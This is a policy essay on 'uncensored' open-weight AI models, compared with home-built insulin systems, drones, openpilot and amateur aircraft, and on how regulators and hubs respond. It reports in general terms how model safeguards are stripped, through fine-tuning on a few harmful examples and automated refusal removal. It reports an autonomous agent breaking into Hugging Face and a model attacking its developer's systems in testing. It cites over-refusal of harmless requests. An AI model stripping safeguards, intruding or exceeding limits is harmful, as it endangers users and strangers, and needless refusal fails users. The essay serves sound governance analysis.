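The researchers classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on missing safeguards. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous. They apparently had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises a company's invoices would presumably count as ambiguous.

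The 25% is a share of public projects, so it is weak evidence of how often people use these models to cause harm. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. A star is roughly a bookmark, so most of the projects have probably had very few users. But fraudsters have good reason to keep working tools private, and this search could not have found private tools.

### How often modified models comply

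A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj (2025) tested this in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had collected 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj chose 20 modified models that covered the main families, favouring large and recent ones, and compared them with five unmodified models.

Each model received 50 requests on subjects such as election disinformation, fraud and evading regulations. An AI model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. The modified models complied with 80.0% of them on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. GPT-5 rated the answers, and its ratings of compliance matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

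One unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, which raised its group's average. The other four averaged about 14%. The gap between modified and unmodified models was widest for harmful instructions, where compliance rose from almost nothing to over 75%, and smallest for requests involving bias. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

The test counted partial answers as compliance, and it measured whether models would answer, not whether their answers would work. A small model may agree to write malware but produce something useless. Working output is a greater concern with newer models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on known flaws in web browsers. The model wrote a working attack in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without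 its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

### What the counts can miss

Both studies found their models mainly by keyword. Sokhansanj's list of 18 terms includes "roleplay" and "unlock", so it may have picked up ordinary storytelling models that still refuse dangerous requests. A keyword search also misses any model whose author removed the safeguards but gave it a bland name. It misses all models that lost their safeguards by accident, since someone whose recipe model has stopped refusing dangerous requests has no reason to label it that way.

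10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand or measure its error rate. If one in ten of the 12,360 repositories it accepted did not belong, about 1,200 would be wrongly included. The GPT-5 check in Sokhansanj's study can't be used to estimate this error rate because it covered a different task.

Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all 8,608 repositories, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. But a person who starts a fresh cloud computer may download the same file again, and a single download can serve thousands of people through an app. Longpre and colleagues counted only one download per user per day, but still found that automated software kept fetching old models that hardly anyone used.

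Counts of widely downloaded models conflict. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025. A year later, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of Hugging Face's 2.96 million models had fewer than 200, leaving only about 426,000 with at least that many. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two sources must have counted differently, but by either count most modified models reach very few people.

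The labels on compressed files are unreliable too. In Sokhansanj's data, repositories labelled as compressed received only 10.1% of downloads, but the account that 10a Labs later identified as the largest redistributor received 21.5% by itself. Many compressed copies must therefore have lacked the label, so the 10.1% figure understates redistributors' share of downloads.

### The reasons people give

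The developer of the automated program has explained his motives to several journalists. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, he compares AI to a search engine and objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what it may say. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. A desire for greater control also helps explain the growth of open models in general, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

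A more everyday complaint is that models refuse harmless requests. In 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The AI Wire's summary, leading closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code for the company's staff, who finished the job with a compressed copy of an open-weight model on their own computers. This is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for removing refusals, because there is no sign in the account that anyone had altered the model they used.

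The head of an AI security company, quoted by Michigan Public, says altered models also help catch criminals and aid cybersecurity research. A terrorism researcher adds that the police could use one to simulate an attack. But the same researcher was disturbed by how cheerfully some of these models encourage people who ask about bombs, which could strongly affect someone isolated and already drawn to violence.

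People in these communities also expect credit for their work, and redistributors seem to give it. 10a Labs could identify the original model family for about 94% of its repositories, often because a copy keeps the original's name. On Hugging Face as a whole, fewer than 30% of models specify a parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), although that figure includes models that have no parent. Redistributors also have a selfish reason to keep a familiar name, since it helps people find the copy. Keeping the name at least lets a careful user look up the original and compare the two.

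These reasons are mostly about what users should be free to do, and much less often about strangers who might get hurt. The volunteers behind Loop also value their users' freedom, but they removed a pump driver from the main version after it miscounted insulin.

### What the hubs forbid

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not automatically violate the policy, so whether it is allowed depends largely on what its author says it is for.

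In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose author had openly advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts still advertised models for attacks, including one that its creators said they had tested on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Other authors could respond to the removal by leaving the word "offensive" out of their models' titles.

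In July, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that they lacked safeguards. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone was a different matter. That seems right, since many people who would try a downloaded model would never remove the safeguards themselves. A researcher whose findings helped make it possible to remove refusals said he felt torn.

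Sexual images of real people have put more pressure on the hubs than text models have. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, July 2026) reported that researchers had found a majority of the site's models would generate such images without the person's consent. That majority is presumably of the image models they examined, since many of the site's models only handle text.

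Civitai, a hub used mainly for image models, went further than Hugging Face. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to imitate real people. Payment companies have more influence than users who file complaints because they can threaten a hub's income.

Ollama has attracted much less attention. There seems to be no public account of it removing a language model for lacking safeguards. One series of models without safeguards, which Ollama's library offers by default, powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found.

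### What happens after a removal

Civitai's ban shows that people can keep sharing models after a site removes them. Users saved many of the models before Civitai removed them, and by July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban probably still reduced casual use, because the models had been easy to browse on Civitai and the new copies were harder to find.

Copies of a language model often exist before anyone asks for the original to be removed. If a hub such as Hugging Face deletes an original that three other accounts have already compressed, all three copies still work. Another copy may be in Ollama's library, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

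The second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study had published 936 compressed copies. Its account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, and 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner deleted them. 10a Labs says the copies still exist elsewhere, but not how many are still available to download. Some probably became harder to get, at least for a while.

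Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a hub that takes three months to remove a model will usually be too late to stop most of the downloads. The developer of the automated program told NPR he was working to keep it available even if the hubs remove the models people make with it.

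## How regulators have treated user-built devices

Regulators have limited control over insulin apps, drones and cars that people modify themselves, much as a model hub can delete a modified model but not the copies people have saved. American regulators have tried four approaches. The FDA cleared a version of the Loop app. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required drones to broadcast their identity, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, demanded proof that comma.ai's first product was safe. Decades earlier, aviation authorities had given home-built aircraft their own legal class.

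### Taking Loop to the FDA

In 2018 Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software, announced that it would turn Loop into a regulated app. Tidepool (2018) estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 people were using the home-built version. Most users had to find an old, out-of-warranty pump second-hand, and many doctors would not recommend an unapproved system. The FDA wanted an organisation to take responsibility for supporting the software and tracking its safety. Tidepool hired Pete Schwamb, Loop's lead maintainer, and Katie DiSimone, known for her work on LoopDocs, and both could keep contributing to the home-built version.

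The FDA had already helped by creating separate classes for the sensor, the pump and the dosing software. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*, the agency expected many closed-loop systems and thought it would be too slow to review a whole system again whenever one part changed. Tidepool applied in December 2020, and the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop 767 days later, on 23 January 2023. The pandemic caused part of the delay. Howard Look, Tidepool's chief executive, told T1D Exchange that one FDA contact had 900 Covid tests waiting for emergency authorisation.

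### What Tidepool had to add

Tidepool kept the community's algorithm but limited its settings. According to the application summary republished by Innolitics, users can't set a glucose target below 87 mg/dL or above 180, and the app warns them if they go outside 100 to 115. They also choose a safety limit between 67 and 110. If the current reading or any predicted value falls below that limit, the app stops insulin and won't recommend a bolus.

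Users have to complete training in the app before they can start. Tidepool analysed the possible hazards, watched 51 people use the app in a simulated setting, and had outside specialists try to break into it. More than 2,900 automated tests ran on every new build, using simulated pumps and sensors that could be made to fail. Tidepool's application to the FDA included an analysis of the problems volunteers had reported on Loop's GitHub pages. Tidepool has published many of its submissions and the minutes of its meetings with the agency, which other projects can use.

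The clinical evidence came from users of the home-built version, in the same research project as the Loop cohort described earlier. Of the 872 participants, only 175 used Loop in roughly the way the new app would allow. They were at least six years old, used one of two approved insulins, and stayed within the app's limits at least 90% of the time. This group had 42.3 severe lows per 100 person-years, compared with 22.6 for all new users and 14.2 for people who were already using Loop when they enrolled.

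So the people who stayed within the limits had severe lows more often. That doesn't show that the limits are harmful, because the 42.3 comes from only 23 events in 14 people, and 13 of those events happened to participants who had also had a severe low in the three months before starting Loop. The groups also overlap, and the researchers followed them for different lengths of time. But the study doesn't support the idea that the limits prevent severe lows. The case for them rests on the reasoning that nobody should be able to set a dangerously low target.

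### A cleared app with no pump

Tidepool Loop has still not reached patients. The FDA would not allow Tidepool to distribute it until a compatible pump had met agreed criteria, and Tidepool doesn't make pumps. It had announced partnerships with Insulet in 2018 and Medtronic in 2019. By 2023, according to DiabetesWise, Tidepool and Medtronic had dropped their joint project, and Insulet was putting all its resources into its own Omnipod products. In mid-2026, Tidepool still described the app on its website as "not currently available for use".

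The algorithm reached patients another way, inside a new pump called twiist. Deka, an engineering company, rewrote the algorithm in a different programming language and put it in the pump, which its partner Sequel Med Tech sells. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how Deka showed that its version behaved like Tidepool's. Deka ran both versions through about a million simulated days, or roughly 2,700 years, of random meals, exercise, sensor errors and other conditions.

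The results matched in 99.76% of cases. The mismatches, about 2,400 days, came from tiny rounding differences between the two computers. If the safety limit is 67 mg/dL, for example, one version might predict 67.0001 and continue insulin while the other predicts 66.9999 and stops it. Deka reviewed every mismatch and found that its version had behaved as expected. A volunteer project could not easily do this much testing, but the tests showed only that Deka had copied Tidepool's algorithm faithfully. A mistake in the original algorithm would have appeared in both versions.

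The clinical evidence still left the FDA uncertain how the algorithm would perform in a broader group of patients, so it said it would order a study of twiist after launch. It had planned the same study for Tidepool Loop, but that study could not begin because Tidepool Loop had no users.

New users of the twiist pump get about three hours of one-to-one training, and the pump works only with sensors that Deka has validated. HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide* reports that Sequel began selling the pump across the United States after a controlled launch. In October 2026 the FDA also cleared the pump for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that in a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, time in range rose from 57% to 73% and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

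twiist is advertised less carefully than it was engineered. Its *Loop Algorithm* page promises a 90% reduction in severe hypoglycaemia and notes that the results come from the home-built Loop on other pumps. The figure appears to come from the roughly tenfold drop in the Loop cohort, which, as explained earlier, can't be credited to the software alone.

Users of the home-built app don't seem to have treated twiist as a threat. In October 2025, Loop and Learn publicised a panel in which people who had switched from Loop to twiist explained how they had prepared and what they liked and disliked. The same newsletter warned everyone else to delay updating their iPhones. People could therefore move to a supported product or stay with the volunteers, and learn about both options from the same source. The FDA had warned against home-built systems in 2019, but it did not make Loop's developers take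 down their code as a condition of clearing Tidepool's version.

### Remote ID for drones

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones to broadcast by radio an identifying number, their position, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the signal. The agency first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule.

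If a manufacturer builds Remote ID into a drone, the drone must test the equipment before each flight and be unable to take off if the equipment isn't working, according to the US rule as reproduced on CustomsMobile. The manufacturer must also design the drone to make tampering harder.

An industry standard for remote identification of drones proposed hiding certain settings from the user. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the FAA accepted the standard but decided that hiding settings might not be enough. It added that the system must protect the broadcast from being altered or disabled "by any person", including the owner. This is harder to achieve with open firmware because the owner can normally change any line of code.

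One of ArduPilot's developers said on the project's forum that the team had asked the FAA, which replied that nothing prevented an open-source solution. Some drone pilots had concluded that the agency would never accept open-source software, which he called "complete nonsense."

ArduPilot's solution was to leave the code open but restrict what a particular circuit board will run. Its *Building Firmware for Production* explains the basic method. A manufacturer gives its Remote ID boards a special identification number. When the drone is switched on, a small program called the bootloader checks that the main firmware has the same number before starting it. If the owner has installed ordinary ArduPilot, the numbers differ and the firmware won't start. The manufacturer can also make the Remote ID settings read-only when it compiles the firmware.

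A skilled owner could defeat this by compiling a version with the right number and different settings. Manufacturers who want stronger protection can sign the firmware with a secret key, so the bootloader rejects any version without a valid signature. Anyone can still read, change and share the code, but a changed copy won't run on that board.

A locked board may conflict with ArduPilot's licence, version 3 of the GPL, which generally requires a company that sells a consumer product containing the software to give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version. The ArduPilot developer dismissed this objection, saying that people who raised it had not read the clause, but he didn't explain his reasoning in that discussion. The clause doesn't cover products made only for industry, so a locked board is less likely to breach the licence in a power-line inspection drone than in one sold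 to hobbyists.

### Whether home-built drones are different

The FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* treats a drone as home-built if an individual made it "solely for education or recreation". Unless the builder sets out to make a drone with built-in Remote ID, the rules for manufacturers don't apply, so the builder doesn't have to prove to the FAA that the firmware resists tampering.

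The drone still has to comply when it flies. Pilot Institute's *Remote ID Rules for Home-Built FPV Drones* explains that the owner can attach a separate broadcasting module or fly inside an FAA-recognised area for drones without Remote ID. A module works a little like openpilot's panda, in that the manufacturer locks down one small part with a single job and the owner can change everything else. ArduPilot's developers have also written open firmware for such modules, with signing and locking features.

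Many hobbyists found the Remote ID rules hard to follow. In the forum thread *Offical Copter Release with Remote ID Support*, a researcher who also flies for fun described buying a Remote ID device for an ArduPilot copter and finding that the standard firmware lacked the necessary settings. The researcher compiled a version that had them, but thought this was beyond the average user and feared that ArduPilot would lose people to other firmware. ArduPilot's developers had deliberately left the feature out because owners might think that switching it on was enough to comply.

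Another participant recommended a standalone module, which would also let the owner keep updating the autopilot. The researcher objected that modules were expensive for a fleet, added weight, and could not stop a drone from taking off when the broadcast wasn't working. These objections seem fair, but a module was still a better choice for most hobbyists than compiling special firmware.

The FAA also gave owners more time to comply. According to Rupprecht Law's *Remote identification*, the agency said in September 2023 that it might not take action over violations before 16 March 2024. The rule was still in force in June 2026. There seems to be no published estimate of how many home-built drones comply, or how many people changed firmware or gave up flying because of the rule.

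### The order to comma.ai

In 2016 comma.ai planned to sell the comma one, a $999 kit that would add driver assistance to certain cars and require a monthly subscription. On 27 October, NHTSA sent the company a special order, a legal demand for information. The agency asked how the product worked, which cars it supported, how the company had tested it and what the company had done to make sure installation was safe. Comma.ai had two weeks to answer and faced fines of up to $21,000 a day if it didn't.

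The order did not ban the comma one, but NHTSA urged Comma.ai not to sell it until the company could ensure that it was safe. Comma.ai had said that drivers would remain responsible for the car. In its reply, the agency raised the reasonable concern that some drivers would rely on the product too much whatever the company told them.

George Hotz cancelled the product the next day and wrote on Twitter that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. On 30 November, comma.ai published openpilot as free, open-source software, along with plans for a device people could build around an ordinary phone. NHTSA no longer had a finished kit to ask about. No technical answers to the agency's questions seem to have become public.

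The company later returned to selling hardware, but its current device ships without the software that controls a car, which makes the legal position less clear. A month before the order, NHTSA had said in guidance that it considered software, including software added after a car's sale, to be motor vehicle equipment. That would give it authority over a company's defective driver-assistance program. Volunteers who maintain a free fork are a harder case. The federal ban on disabling a car's required safety equipment applies to businesses such as manufacturers, dealers and repair shops, not to private owners working on their own cars.

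For almost ten years after the order, NHTSA appears to have taken no public enforcement action against comma.ai. The investigation it opened in September 2026, described earlier, has not yet produced a finding. If NHTSA decides that openpilot has a safety defect, it can seek a recall, but a recall would not automatically fix the forks.

In 2016 NHTSA was asking questions about the comma one, which nobody had yet bought. It is now investigating software that is already in wide use, some of it in versions that comma.ai did not write. The comma one might have been no safer, since the same company would have written its software, but NHTSA would have known which company sold it, and that company would have known its customers.

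### Amateur-built aircraft

Americans can legally build an aircraft at home and fly it with passengers. The FAA does not require the design to meet the standards for factory-built aircraft, but amateur builders must have made more than half of the aircraft for their own education or recreation. They usually prove this with photographs and a building log.

An FAA inspector or an authorised private inspector then examines the aircraft and its paperwork. The inspector doesn't fully check the design and can't see everything inside a finished wing. If the aircraft passes, the builder receives an experimental certificate with operating limits.

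The first limits apply during test flying, when the aircraft has to stay within an assigned area away from crowded places. This period usually lasts 25 hours if the engine and propeller are an approved combination and 40 hours if they are not. The FAA now also accepts a plan based on completing set test tasks instead of a fixed number of hours. The builder can't take passengers during this period, but a qualified second pilot may help on board under certain conditions. At the end, the builder records in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and has no dangerous characteristics.

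After that, the builder can carry passengers but can't charge them. The pilot must tell each passenger that the aircraft is experimental, and a notice in the cabin must say that it doesn't meet the federal standards for ordinary aircraft. This is more useful than a disclaimer on a download page, because it reaches people who didn't build the machine while they can still decide not to fly. The two people in the back seat in the Louisiana crash had no legal right to such a warning.

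The aircraft needs an inspection every year. After a major change, such as a different type of propeller, it normally has to go back to test flying for at least five hours. AAPS has no equivalent rule. A user who has completed the objectives can install a new version with a changed algorithm and go straight back to closed loop.

### Accident rates for home-built aircraft

The most detailed official study is still the one that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, published in 2012. Home-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet, which excludes airlines and the military. In 2011 they had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents. Taking the fleet share as exactly 10%, the number of fatal accidents per aircraft, relative to the rest of the fleet, was

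(21 ÷ 10) ÷ (79 ÷ 90) ≈ 2.4 times as high.

The gap per hour of flying was probably wider, since home-built aircraft tend to fly fewer hours a year. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents builders, has reported fewer fatal accidents since then. A lower yearly count doesn't by itself mean the rate fell, because the amount of flying also changes.

Home-built aircraft are still less safe than factory-built ones, but the rules make it possible to measure the difference, because owners register their aircraft, the FAA surveys them about their flying hours, and investigators examine accidents. Nobody can make the same comparison for home-built insulin systems or drones.

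The study also found that the rules were weak for second-hand aircraft. More than half of the home-built aircraft that crashed in 2011 had been bought used. More accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft than on the first flight of a newly built one. The FAA requires test flying when an aircraft is new, but a later buyer can normally fly it without repeating those tests. This buyer hasn't learned how the aircraft works by building it, and is much like someone who downloads a modified model.

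### Who stayed within reach of safety advice

The amateur-built aircraft class has the clearest record of keeping builders in contact with people who can help them. Builders have a reason to contact the FAA because they need its certificate to fly legally. Volunteers from the Experimental Aircraft Association also look over unfinished aircraft and help builders prepare for the first flight. When the National Transportation Safety Board found that early flights were especially dangerous, the FAA could respond by allowing a second pilot on some test flights.

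The FDA's clearance of Tidepool Loop also seems to have kept users in contact with people who could help them. Those who moved to twiist gained a trainer and a manufacturer that has to handle complaints, while those who stayed with Loop still had its volunteers. But the algorithm took about seven years from Tidepool's announcement to reach the market in a pump, and twiist's approval doesn't help people in countries where it isn't sold.

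NHTSA's order to comma.ai is the best example of a response that pushed people away from the regulator. Openpilot's users could still get advice from comma.ai and from each other, but NHTSA lost an early chance to examine the product, and the software spread through forks whose developers the agency had never contacted. Hotz might have released the code anyway, so these results can't all be blamed on the order.

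There is less evidence on Remote ID. Forum posts show that the tamper-resistance rules confused people and made compliant firmware harder to install, which could have led some hobbyists to abandon ArduPilot or not comply at all. The separate module let them comply and keep the firmware, its updates and the forum where other users could help them.

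## Governing open-weight models that users modify

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads it normally doesn't have to add equipment or get permission. By comparison, drone owners can attach a radio module to comply with the law, and aircraft builders need a certificate before they fly. The AI laws in force in late 2026 mostly apply to the companies that train the largest models. Reducing the danger from modified versions is therefore largely up to the original developers, who can act before release, and the hubs and hosting companies, which can act afterwards.

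### Europe's one-third rule

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market. It doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

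The usual way to estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations involved, is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, that gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels, uses

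6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is 50,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the hobbyist would need 5 trillion tokens.

Some developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models. If a modifier can't find or estimate this figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The hobbyist still uses about 7,000 times less compute than the lower threshold.

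Someone who crosses the threshold has to document only their own changes and the data they added, and needs a copyright policy only for that data. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they can skip some of the documentation. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

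The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. It says in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Our hobbyist has another reason not to worry, because the Act counts a model as on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it.

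### What a compute test misses

The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to how much harm the change could do. In the 2023 study mentioned earlier, Qi and colleagues also found that training on ten harmful examples could undo much of a commercial chat model's safety training. Training the 8-billion-weight model on ten examples of 500 tokens each, shown five times, would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about one 200-millionth of the threshold. Some methods of removing a model's refusals involve no training.

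The test can also apply to harmless changes. A company that trained the same model on another 6 trillion tokens of legal and scientific text would become a provider, even if the training made the model no more dangerous.

In principle, the Commission could treat a tiny change as significant. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission assesses significance case by case. But the one-third figure is the only number the Commission has given, so modifiers who want to know whether their change counts as significant will probably check only that.

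Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly assign responsibility for changes below the threshold. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, although nobody has to tell the provider about the change. A model that someone publishes under their own name or trademark may be an exception. It is also unclear whether one person's repeated modifications count together toward the threshold. If five people in succession each used a tenth of the original compute, their modifications would total half the original compute, although none of the five would have exceeded the threshold alone.

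A provider could try to fix this by contract. Orrick suggests requiring licensees to report their changes, allow audits and cover fines. That is practical for a company with a few dozen paying customers, but for a free model with thousands of anonymous users, such terms would be unenforceable and could also disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption. The Commission does accept proportionate licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

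One newer EU rule, an amendment to the AI Act, applies regardless of compute. It bans systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose and systems whose providers took no reasonable measures to prevent it, so a small correction file trained in an hour on one graphics card could bring a system under the ban. The rule works because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output precisely. This would be harder for a model that merely answers more questions than the original, since some of those answers would help a novelist or a security researcher.

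### American and Chinese rules

Congress has passed no law on who is responsible for a modified model. The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for new frontier models, but American open-weight models are exempt, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) takes the exemption to cover Chinese models too. In August the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders couldn't check what it exempts.

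On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, which Anthropic hosted itself. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't verify every user's nationality. If the models had been open-weight, Anthropic could not have switched off the copies that users had downloaded. A licensing rule for open weights might also face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

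State laws set thresholds far above anything a hobbyist does. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the number used in the original training of the 8-billion-weight model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also targets the largest developers. Ordinary laws on fraud, hacking and medical devices still apply to people who misuse a model or sell one for a regulated purpose.

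China's 2023 regulation on generative AI applies to companies that offer services to the public in China. A firm that builds a public chatbot on a modified Qwen model must comply, but someone who runs the same model privately generally doesn't have to. The regulation calls for equal emphasis on development and security. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, found the same pairing in a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

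China has since moved towards control. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export rules for 23 AI technologies, with mandatory advance registration for some exports until the list is final. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban malicious-code generation and restrict tools that find security flaws. Uploading weights to a foreign hub could presumably count as an export, depending on the final text.

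China's Supreme People's Court has chosen a fault-based approach to injuries from generative AI software, so a victim has to show more than harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that the standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. A chatbot that suggests an insulin dose and a program that delivers one could therefore fall under different standards.

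### Which community practices would work for models

The insulin, drone and driver-assistance projects rely on seven practices that someone could try on open-weight models.

| Practice | Who would act | Main cost | After someone saves a copy offline | Against harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | developer or hub | identity checks, fewer users | fails once an approved user reposts the file | deters casual misuse |
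| Automated safety tests | hub, when someone uploads a model | computing time, disputes over results | result stays valid for an identical copy | finds accidental damage |
| Conditions on the original name | developer | legal work, less traceable models | depends on redistributors | very little |
| Warnings tied to a version | hubs and makers of programs that run models | maintaining a list | works if the program goes online | helps if the user is careful |
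| Expiry | app makers and hosting companies | researchers can't repeat old experiments | fails for a bare weight file | very little |
| Incident reporting | hosting companies and hubs | staff to investigate | fails if nobody can identify the file | may reveal a pattern |
| Exclusion from shared services | hubs, cloud and payment companies | wrongful bans | works for models too large to run at home | can stop some misuse |

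European law allows for staged access. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can verify users and keep the open-source exemption if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. An article on the policy site Just Security objects that identity checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. The second objection matters more for safety, because a fraudster with a valid passport would pass the checks.

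MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has tried another kind of staged release. It restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and is offering them separately to a limited number of research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. The company said M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems during testing. The restrictions can still hold after people copy the model if the public weights lack the withheld abilities. If MiniMax only trained the model not to use them, fine-tuning might bring them back.

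Automated tests are probably cheaper than people expect. Suppose a hub sends each new language model 500 requests and gets a 500-token reply to each. A graphics card that produces 2,000 tokens a second would finish in about two minutes. Testing 3 million models would take around 100,000 hours, or $200,000 at $2 an hour. Large models would cost much more to test, and somebody would have to grade the answers, but many of the hub's models don't produce text and wouldn't need this test.

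Deciding what to do with the results is harder. A hub could show how often a modified model refuses dangerous requests, next to the original model's rate. If training had damaged a recipe model's refusals, its developer and anyone about to download it would then know. But a developer who had removed the refusals deliberately would be happy with a rate of zero, and some users would search for it. The hub would have to decide separately whether to host such a model.

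Comma.ai withholds its name from forks that alter safety code, so users can more easily see which versions the company stands behind. Meta's recent Llama licences instead require the names of modified models to begin with "Llama", which makes their ancestry easier to trace. A developer could combine the two approaches by reserving the plain name for its own releases and requiring everyone else to write something like "modified from". In Europe, a modifier who publishes under their own name may also take over responsibility for the model, so a naming rule could have unintended legal effects.

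A program that checked models against a list of faulty versions would recognise each file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so a warning about the original file wouldn't reach users of compressed copies. Redistributors could solve most of this problem by recording the fingerprint of the file they started from. They already automate the compression, so adding one line to the output would take little work.

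Incident reports are most useful to hosting companies, which can search their logs after a complaint. They can also replace a faulty version for all their users at once, or retire it after a set date. These measures cover only people who use a hosted copy, but that probably includes many users of the largest models.

Exclusion would also work better on larger models. MiniMax's M4 has 2.7 trillion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 1,350 gigabytes, enough to fill 17 graphics cards of 80 gigabytes each. The file fits on a few hard disks, but most people would have to rent computers to run the model, and the rental company could refuse. An 8-billion-weight model at the same compression fits on a laptop. Exclusion is therefore most useful against misuse that needs the strongest models, such as sophisticated hacking, and nearly useless against scam letters that a small model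 can write.

### What developers can do before release

Everything in the table comes after someone has published the weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall them. Before release, developers have three main ways to reduce the danger. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, make the model resist later changes, or find out what a deliberately modified version can do.

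Filtering training data has produced the best results so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then trained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

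Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the original training data. A determined group could use more, though it would first have to find good texts on the subject. Putting dangerous information in the prompt is an easier way around the filter, because the models could still use it. A model connected to a search engine might find that information itself.

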